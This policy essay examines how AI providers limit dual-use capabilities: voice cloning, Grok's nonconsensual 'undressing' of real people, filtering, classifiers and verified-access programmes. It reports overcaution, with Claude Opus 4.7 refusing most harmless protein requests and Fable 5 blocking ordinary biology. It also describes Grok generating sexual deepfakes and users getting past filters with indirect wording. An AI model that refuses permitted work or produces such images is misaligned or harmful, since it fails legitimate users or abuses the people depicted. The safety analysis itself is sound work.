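OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. In November 2023 the company released a text-to-speech API that ran on this model but offered only six preset voices, made with professional actors, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. In March 2024 it previewed custom voices with a small group of trusted partners. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024) reported that the company kept custom voices from the public because of possible misuse and gave no release date.

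OpenAI was still selling synthetic speech, but only in preset voices. Someone who wants a blog post read aloud rarely needs a particular person's voice, so the presets meet most of the demand at little risk. The restriction mainly hurts people who need one specific voice, especially those who have lost their own through illness. Like vaccine researchers, they are few but have a lot at stake.

A commentary from GZERO Media argued that OpenAI didn't need a limited trial to learn the risks. Fraudsters had already made robocalls in President Biden's voice and sent parents messages that sounded like their children asking for money. That point is fair, but the preview had other aims, including encouraging companies to phase out voice-based authentication, which accepts a caller's voice as proof of identity. Delaying release gives banks time to change their systems, but it does little to protect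 parents from these scams.

The law can also apply to misuse outside OpenAI's control. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted that in February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission outlawed robocalls that use AI-generated voices. That rule applies whichever tool the caller used.

### Grok and the images of January 2026

A version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have it undress a real person in a photograph by posting a short instruction. According to Computer Weekly, AI Forensics studied a week of posts mentioning Grok, starting on 25 December, and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those were of people presenting as women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026)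 cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

X's safety team first blamed users, warning on 3 January that people who prompted Grok for illegal material could lose their accounts, but announced no change to the function, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 14 January, two days after the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", DW reported.

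The new limits were uneven. X applied different rules to the Grok account and the Grok tab, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down*. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. The British charity SWGfL objected that protection was still being added after the abuse had happened.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician still available on Grok's website. Users had got past the filters by describing scenes indirectly. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), Canada's privacy commissioner reached a preliminary view that xAI had lacked proper safeguards from the start, and the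 commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new ones worked.

The main official cases were still open in late 2026. As of 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and had made no finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved. On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, now its parent company (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). They argue that Musk's businesses chose to avoid safeguards when they designed the chatbot (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

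### What people could do and what they would do

The three quantities come out very differently for the three functions.

| Function | What it adds for a misuser | Legitimate demand | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a stranger's face | A name from one photograph | Moderate, and many identity checks need only people who have enrolled | Face-search websites |
| Cloning a voice | A convincing impersonation without any acting skill | Very high for people losing their voice, modest for most others | Other cloning tools |
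| Sexualising a photograph of a real person | A realistic image without any editing skill | Close to nil without that person's consent | "Nudifier" sites and open-weight image models |

If the availability of substitutes were the only test, xAI would have had a good excuse, because anyone who used Grok to undress a colleague in a photo could have used a dedicated nudifier site instead. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that these sites offer the first few images free to anyone with an email address.

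Most people who would use a chatbot to create a fake nude of someone probably wouldn't seek out a nudifier site to do it. Suppose a chatbot has 80 million users, and one in 1,000 would type the request into an app that was already open, but only one in 10,000 would look for a nudifier site. At these invented rates, 80,000 people would misuse the chatbot, of whom only 8,000 would otherwise have gone to such a site. A block would prevent nine tenths of the misuse, even though all 80,000 people could have used a nudifier site instead.

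A provider should therefore estimate what people would do after a refusal, which may be much less than what they could do. This difference matters less for biological weapons, because anyone who gets far with one has to be persistent, and it does little to protect someone whose stalker is determined.

Building a function into a social network can also make each misuse more harmful. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that putting Grok inside X gave its deepfakes a much wider audience. A deepfake is harmful even if it stays on one person's computer, but Grok could post it where the victim's friends and employer would see it.

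### Whose consent counts

Consent already matters in cybersecurity, where an attack on a company's network is legitimate if the company has asked for it. It matters even more for intimate images, where the same picture can be a couple's private business or a serious abuse, depending almost entirely on whether the person in it agreed.

The person harmed is often someone other than the customer, so checking the customer's identity isn't enough. A photographer with a verified name and a professional licence has no more right to make a fake nude image of a neighbour than an anonymous user. The provider needs evidence from the person whose face, voice or body is involved.

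Before cloning a voice, a provider could ask the speaker to read out a random sentence, then compare that recording with the sample. A thief with a recording of someone else would find this test hard to pass without another cloning tool. But a patient who can no longer speak would fail it too, and may have only old recordings, just as the thief does. Someone would have to check such cases by hand, perhaps with a hospital's help.

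A provider can't ask a stranger to consent to face identification until the system has identified them. It can avoid this problem by searching only among people who enrolled beforehand. A blind user could then find out which enrolled friends are in a photograph without the system naming everyone else in it. But enrolment isn't always a free choice, since a driver who refuses a face check may lose their job.

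### Harm that a provider can count

When the harm is a rare catastrophe, a provider might have to answer millions of malicious requests to learn how dangerous they are. But AI Forensics needed only a week of public posts to show how people were using Grok. A provider can count abusive images before and after changing a safeguard and know within days whether the change worked.

Frequent misuse also makes a warning sign more reliable. In the earlier hacking example, so few users meant harm that one red flag raised the chance of bad intent to only about 0.5%. If one in five requests to change a real person's clothing were abusive, an equally strong flag would raise the chance to about 93%. The provider can also inspect the finished image, since the image itself is harmful. Inspecting the output doesn't help in the same way with a cloned voice, because "I've lost my phone, call me on this number"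 is harmful only when an impostor says it.

Victims may not learn of an image until long after others have seen it. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women and four men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, and 22 were the subject of pages that placed a link to a nudifier tool beside their biography or portrait. A provider that only counted complaints would miss much of this, so it has to look for misuse itself.

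### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* requires consent "for that generation or manipulation", so agreeing to be photographed, or to an earlier nude picture, isn't enough. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material and makes no exception for consent.

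A company breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for making such material. It also breaks the rule if such material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without much technical work, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. This second condition covers general image generators. It lets companies keep the underlying ability to make images and choose among measures such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the prohibited material.

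The ban doesn't cover cartoons, pictures that reveal no intimate parts, or edits that only brighten an existing nude. Clothes try-on tools and medical imaging remain lawful if they reveal no intimate parts or the person consents, and doctors can act without consent in an emergency. The ban also doesn't cover a realistic fake of a colleague in a bikini, although that may break other laws. X's January rule for the Grok account was stricter about such images.

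Companies that violate the EU ban on AI nudification tools can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Enforcement is less certain. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

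### Weighing or prohibiting

The case for a flat prohibition begins with whose interests count. The misuse-use formula counts only legitimate value, so someone has to decide what is legitimate before doing any arithmetic. Without that limit, if 1,000 people would each pay $5 to see a fake nude of an actor, the calculation would include $5,000 of benefit to set against the actor's distress. The EU's legislators decided the question by treating these images as sexual violence. Once the viewers' enjoyment is excluded, very little benefit remains to weigh against the harm.

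A prohibition also depends less on a company's opinion of its own product. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service, yet Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". But Vergnolle asks whether Europe should enforce its existing rules before adding more.

That is a strong objection for X, since the older rules already applied to it. It is weaker for nudifier sites because, as Shultz and colleagues point out, the strictest existing duties cover only the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, many of them offshore. They want the ban to cover sites that direct visitors to nudifiers, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility. A government can make substitutes harder to reach, which a provider acting alone cannot do.

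The case for weighing benefits against harms is much stronger for faces and voices. A ban on voice cloning would deprive people with degenerative illnesses of a familiar voice to stop frauds that criminals can commit with other tools. A ban on face matching would end checks that protect Uber's passengers. Both functions have enough legitimate value that a provider should first look for a narrower restriction, such as preset voices or a search limited to enrolled faces.

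Officials applying the EU's ban still have to weigh harms against legitimate uses when they decide which safeguards are "reasonable". A filter that blocked every picture showing skin would stop swimwear shops and dermatologists as well as abusers. AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigned on the text before its adoption, worried that a ban could make careful open-source developers liable for what strangers did with their models. The final regulation partly addresses this concern, because what a developer is expected to do about reported misuse depends in part on how the system was released.

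A provider should therefore treat the lack of consent as decisive for sexualised images of real people, and use the three quantities only to design the filter. It should expect the filter to block some harmless pictures, and test how many. A rival image generator with fewer limits is no reason to reconsider, since the person in the picture hasn't consented to that generator's images either.

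## Can the capability be removed or blocked without damaging the rest?

When a provider withholds a capability, how much honest users lose depends partly on whether the provider can remove it without damaging related useful work. Facts about a dangerous virus may be fairly easy to separate, because few people need them and they come from a small share of the text a model learns from. Exploit-writing is much harder to separate because it relies on the same understanding of code that programmers use to fix bugs.

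A provider can test whether a capability is separable by measuring how much a method reduces it, how much related knowledge is lost, and whether general performance changes. The results depend heavily on the method.

### Filtering the training data

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of documents. Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining starts.

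In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data could keep models from learning about biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and measured this knowledge with a public set of questions on dual-use biology. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which eliminated 8.42% of pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless, which cut removals in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

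The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that stopped them from comparing the multiple-choice options. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated skills. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific writing, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

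That attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text may be the bigger obstacle, since the question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make. A state weapons programme may already have such text.

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. More aggressive filtering mainly damaged performance in ordinary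 chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target.

Filtering training data more finely can reduce the damage to other capabilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a biology paper with a few medical sentences could lose only those sentences. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one 30th.

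These results are some evidence that a capability can be removed without damaging the rest, but Rathi and Radford removed nearly all of medicine. A provider that wants to keep clinical virology and remove only what would help someone make a weapon would find the two much harder to separate. All three experiments also used models far smaller and weaker than today's best.

Outsiders can't tell how much companies already filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such details.

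### Documents that restore missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well, even though they had not learned such facts in training.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can search for the right document could read it without the model. That limits the uplift, but a capable model may understand a paper much better than a novice does, and can explain it or adapt its methods to the novice's equipment.

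The problem is probably greater for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. The models in the experiment were simpler, and each passage contained the answer. A reasoning model with a search tool could collect several papers, combine them with general biology and work out a step that isn't in any of them. Removing a fact gives less protection if the model can derive it again, and the general skills it would use are the ones customers pay for.

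A provider can also use this weakness to give trusted users access to the withheld capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connecting a filtered model to it only for those users. The provider could then help a vaccine laboratory with restricted material without training a second model.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A company that wanted both a public version and a virology version would have to train each separately, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a method called GRAM for getting both versions from one training run.

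GRAM relies on gradient routing. For each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight in the network to improve the model's predictions. Training normally changes every weight, but gradient routing uses the text's label to determine which weights may change.

GRAM adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it. In the main experiment on real text, the general weights were frozen for about half of such batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them as frozen during this step. Letting them learn from the other half improves the model's grasp of the subject. After training, the provider can delete the virology module or leave it switched on for approved users.

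The researchers tested a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run produced 16 possible versions. Deleting a module reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to normal. Training five separately filtered models would have needed five times as much computing.

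When half the training text had no labels, GRAM removed a subject more thoroughly than filtering did. After removal with GRAM, the model predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model given 60% of the normal training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology text in the training data, whereas with GRAM, a module that has begun to specialise in virology seems to absorb much of that text.

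Much of the remaining 60% is probably general language, since a model can predict many of the words in a virology paper without knowing any virology. The gap between keeping a module and deleting it widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is small.

The test of resistance to fine-tuning was also mild. It used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. The researchers measured how well a model without its cybersecurity module predicted text from cybersecurity research papers, but they did not test whether it could still write exploits.

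That distinction matters because, according to Zhang and colleagues, better coding, reasoning and autonomy make each new model more useful to attackers. No provider would confine those abilities to a removable module. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method. They also don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

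Wybitul has proposed a related design in which the model would store its virology knowledge in a module and activate it when a question called for it. Activating the module would trigger a check of the user's credentials. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large model.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is far cheaper than repeating pretraining, because it works on a finished model, but it usually leaves much of the knowledge in place.

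Roland and colleagues trained a model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the forbidden subject, but a little fine-tuning reversed most of the effect. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text. Against direct questions, it worked about as well as filtering, with similarly minor effects on general ability. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, so a business that adapted such a model to its own paperwork could remove the safeguard by accident.

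Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, in that it stopped models from using dangerous information in a passage they had just read. Models with both safeguards performed best overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

### Training the model to refuse

A model trained to refuse keeps its knowledge and can consider wording and context, so in principle it can explain a software flaw but refuse to use it to attack someone.

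OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from OpenAI's own test, so they don't show what share of real attackers Astra would stop. Real users also face classifiers and account monitoring.

A model could score 100% on that test by refusing everything, so readers also need to know how often it refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's announcement didn't give that figure, but the company expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Refusal training can easily make a model refuse harmless requests on related topics. This may have happened with Claude Opus 4.7, which refused three quarters of harmless requests about human proteins.

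OpenAI can also vary the limit by account. Astra refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Some researchers had worried that a model without dangerous knowledge would fail to recognise what it should refuse. This result suggests that a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

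### Classifiers

A classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so it doesn't damage answers to the requests it lets through. However, it requires extra computing, adds delays and wrongly flags some harmless requests.

Anthropic designed its first Constitutional Classifiers system mainly to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first system cut the success rate of attempted bypasses from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that it increased refusals by about 19 in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or 0.38 percentage points.

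The newer system works in two stages. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, reads the main model's internal activity as the model writes. This takes little extra computation because the main model has already done most of it. If the probe detects something suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the request and answer together. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the stronger classifier can dismiss them before the user notices.

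In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports this added cost as 3.5% of what the old system added. Testers spent 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked across all the target questions.

A user of Fable 5 might find the one-in-2,000 figure hard to believe, largely because of what Anthropic asked the classifiers to block. A narrow rule against weapons help affects few ordinary conversations, while Fable's launch rule covered almost all biology. Better classifiers would make fewer mistakes in applying that rule, but they would still block ordinary biology questions.

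With Fable 5.1, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from more precise detection, and part from allowing everyone to look for software flaws. A provider should report the two effects separately, because only the first is an improvement in its classifier.

### Released weights and verified users

The best method depends on whether the developer will keep control of the model and whether some users should have the capability.

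| Method | Does it survive the release of the weights? | Can verified users get the capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Largely, unless users supply the missing text | Yes, through a second model or a restricted database |
| Removable modules | Probably, if the developer deletes them first | Yes, by switching a module on |
| Unlearning | Poorly, because fine-tuning can restore the knowledge | Yes, through a copy of the original model |
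| Refusal training | Poorly, for the same reason | Yes, through a more permissive version |
| Classifiers | No, because users can run the model without them | Yes, by changing the settings for an account |

A developer of open-weight models therefore has the strongest reason to filter training data, and has to decide before pretraining which knowledge to leave out. If it discovers a dangerous capability only when testing the finished model, it may have to start again or keep the weights private.

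A company that runs its own model can wait for those tests and then adjust a classifier in weeks, as Anthropic did with biology. Classifiers suit exploit-writing especially well, because they can block a particular use of coding skill without removing the skill. But the dangerous ability remains in the model, so anyone who defeats the safeguards or steals the weights can use it.

### Fallback or refusal?

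Tests of Fable 5 at launch show that users can get much more from fallback to another model than from refusal. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, an independent testing company, on graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure.

Switching to Opus helped less on long projects. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with checkable results, Fable completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When its safeguards diverted work to Opus, 17.6% of tasks were completed. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole gap, but Opus alone completed only 15.8% of tasks across the whole test.

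Fallback can also affect later messages that have nothing to do with the flagged one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The conversation may then fall back again, because it still contains the flagged text. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a message is flagged, and they can reword the request. The weaker model's answer is labeled, unlike an answer that a provider has secretly made worse.

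Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is safe only if that model lacks the dangerous capability or has adequate safeguards of its own. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, which it considers less capable of the research it is concerned about. But it refuses outright when someone tries to extract a model's internal reasoning to train a competitor. Sending that request to Opus 5 might give that person another good model's reasoning to copy.

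## When should verified users get what others are refused?

Giving verified users access to a blocked capability can recover much of the value lost by blocking it for everyone, because a hospital's security team can then get help that an unverified user can't. But the provider has to decide whom to trust, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

### The same question from two people

Wybitul argues for access controls using the example of a question about viral surface proteins, which is harmless from an immunology student and dangerous from someone altering a virus. Both can ask it in the same words, and an attacker can easily lie about having a university job. Wybitul therefore wants providers to check evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity document, an employer's confirmation or a government certificate.

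The danger of a request depends on its content, who is asking and why, so a credential provides only part of the information needed to judge it. A biosafety certificate is strong evidence that someone knows how to handle pathogens but much weaker evidence of what they plan to do with them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes Anthropic's account of five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The cases don't prove bad intent, since such research can have an innocent purpose, but they suggest that some of the most worrying requests come from people with scientific training.

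### Detect, check, decide

Under Wybitul's proposal, experts divide a sensitive subject into small pieces of knowledge. For a dangerous pathogen, these might be how to obtain, grow and purify it, and how to run the specialised equipment. The experts rate each piece by how often it helps harmless and harmful projects, then choose the proof a user must provide. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a sign that this can work, because its schedules list the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

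The system then follows three steps for each answer:

1. **Detect.** A classifier checks whether the model's answer falls into a restricted category.
2. **Check.** The system looks up whether the user has completed the verification for that category.
3. **Decide.** A verified user gets the answer, and an unverified user gets a refusal that names the missing proof. If the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model answer but keep fuller records and review the answer before the user sees it.

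Because the default is refusal, someone who splits a forbidden project into ordinary-looking questions would still need a credential for the sensitive ones. For moderate risks, Wybitul suggests commercial identity checks, which cost under $2 per user. These checks reveal little about a person's intentions, but they discourage some attackers and give investigators a name if something goes wrong.

Where a provider already refuses everyone, verification gives honest users an option and takes nothing from them. Wybitul argues that this makes it a strict improvement, but that holds for safety only if almost no attacker passes the check, because a verification programme will eventually admit someone it shouldn't, while a general block admits nobody.

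Requiring verification for answers that are now freely available is harder to justify, because it inconveniences people who had no problem before. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But as with Fable 5's biology block, an average across all users is a poor measure of the burden on virologists, who might face the check all day.

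Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Current programmes are simpler, and mostly relax the safeguards on an approved account instead of matching each answer to a particular certificate.

### From invited partners to open applications

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its example was the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or a break-in. Verified users would meet fewer obstacles in such work but still could not use the model to steal data, make or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. Researchers who wanted more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

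The programme's successor, Daybreak, has two levels. According to OpenAI, Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware and checking that patches work, while Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments. Even after a team is approved, an administrator has to enable Daybreak, and users then turn it on for the requests that need it, so the rest of the team's work stays under the ordinary limits.

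Anthropic started with a much smaller group, the partners in Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. A separate Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the company's weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that the company had reorganised that programme into three levels, all of which include Mythos models, and would move Glasswing members to the highest.

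By December, individual researchers could apply for the lowest level on an ordinary paid plan, according to the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still describes the model as available to "vetted organizations", although the programme also admits individuals. The company went from about 50 chosen partners to open applications in roughly six months. This order was reasonable because the first partners were easy to identify and could fix flaws that affect many other people.

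The table compares the two cybersecurity programmes with GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of biology models, as they stood in late 2026.

| | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations only for Red Team and Specialized Access | Individuals for Blue; organisations, with a few exceptions, for Red | Organisations with business agreements; US university labs through a separate plan |
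| What the company checks | Identity, security work and account security; evidence of professional testing for Red Team | Identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen security more widely | Research purpose, governance and ability to control access |
| What approval unlocks | Defense: malware analysis and confirming flaws. Red Team: writing exploits and penetration testing. Specialized: testing critical infrastructure | Blue: fewer refusals on some earlier models. Red: fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to cyber models | Advanced biology, with a more capable model at the higher level |
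| What stays blocked | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious aim | Malicious or unauthorised work | Help that would enable biological weapons, and harmful hacking |
| What monitoring follows | Stored data and human review of automated flags, with some exemptions | Some safeguards remain, and approval doesn't include an exemption from data storage | Classifiers, account signals and specialist review |

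Anthropic and OpenAI both let individuals do defensive work, but they set different limits. A verified individual can use Anthropic's newest Mythos model to confirm that a flaw is real. On OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, an individual with Blue access gets the same safeguards as everyone else. Neither company lets individuals apply for the level that covers writing exploits.

The companies also have rules to stop approved customers from passing the capability on to people the provider has never checked. OpenAI doesn't let these customers extend Daybreak to their own customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside service, and so far accepts only services and products whose customers can't instruct the model or see its raw output.

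### Vetting as the main safeguard

Biologists have had similar programmes for longer. OpenAI's earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was open to selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could create "high friction for some researchers". Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations its most capable models for internal research and development. A vaccine company in the programme can keep using Opus 5.5 for virology questions, which would usually be switched to Opus 5.

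GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released in June 2026, relies on vetting more than the other programmes do. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and deployed no automated system to block dangerous answers as the model writes them. The company calls trusted access the "primary safeguard". The model should still refuse a malicious request that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but an attacker inside an approved laboratory would have good reason to disguise the request as normal work.

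Before approving an organisation, OpenAI checks that it has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model and proper oversight of its research. OpenAI also verifies that private applicants are real businesses and screens them for legal compliance. Approved customers must limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI then watches for activity that doesn't fit the approved purpose, and can narrow or revoke access.

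*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for biology models, based on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. In the first layer, research institutions vouch for their users. The second compares each biological sequence the model generates with known ones, to catch dangerous designs immediately. The third looks for patterns over time that don't match the user's declared research. The layers are meant to complement each other, because an identity check can't detect someone who begins with honest work and slowly moves towards misuse.

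GPT-Rosalind-5.5 launched with versions of the first and third layers but not the second, so only the model's own refusals could stop a dangerous answer before the user saw it. Launching without the second layer is easier to defend because the model wasn't much better than the public one. It scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% on a genomics test, compared with 20.4%. The main benefit for many laboratories was probably fewer refusals.

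OpenAI has since divided the programme into two levels. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery level for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and a Research level for frontier biology, which includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Organisations face a more demanding review to get Research access, but are then monitored less strictly than Discovery users.

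There is a practical reason to relax automated monitoring at the Research level, since frontier virology would constantly set off alarms. But doing so treats vetting as a substitute for monitoring, when the two catch different problems. The Research level unlocks the most dangerous help, so a mistake there would do the most damage. If automated alerts are too noisy for that work, specialists could periodically compare a laboratory's use of the model with the project it described.

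### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Verification checks who applied for access, but someone else may be using the account six months later. That risk grows with the number of people on each approved team, which is a good reason for Anthropic to cap Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until its number of users is back within the limit.

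Suppose each approved person has a one in 5,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of the account. A team of 75 then has about a 1.5% chance of an incident each year, and a team of 25 has about 0.5%. With 1,000 teams of 75, the provider should expect about 15 incidents a year, even if it made no mistakes in approving people.

Much of Anthropic's programme is therefore ordinary computer security. Defense Access users need an extra login step, and the keys their software uses to reach the model expire within seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, the company will stop accepting these keys at this level and will require a login method that resists phishing. Organisations applying for the higher levels must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use.

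These measures do little against a trusted employee whose harmful project resembles their normal work. The provider needs the employer's help with that risk. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the company's general models, requires customers to have channels for reporting misconduct and to name someone responsible for insider threats. Customers must also report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and giving false information on the form is a serious breach of contract.

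The contract makes lying riskier than it is for an anonymous chatbot user, as do the end-user controls in export law. But OpenAI and Anthropic both rely partly on what customers say about their own security. Checking some of those statements each year would give a provider better evidence than a one-time declaration.

Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel an approved organisation to hand over access. An honest applicant may still be a poor choice if a government can order it to share what it has. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or use it for something else.

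### Who has trouble getting in

A large bank can easily produce most of what Anthropic asks of an organisation's own testing team, such as an audited security certificate, the name of the team's leader and a report from an earlier test. Established testing firms can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without such proof must be at least a year old, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who works alone may be just as trustworthy but unable to meet that standard.

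AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a better experience. Anthropic's safeguards blocked its author's work one morning, and the company approved the author for the verification programme about three hours later. The author thought that published work linked to a specific organisation had made the difference. This was one application under the older, simpler system, but it suggests that a record of published work can speed up verification. People who are starting out, or whose employers don't let them publish, may not have one.

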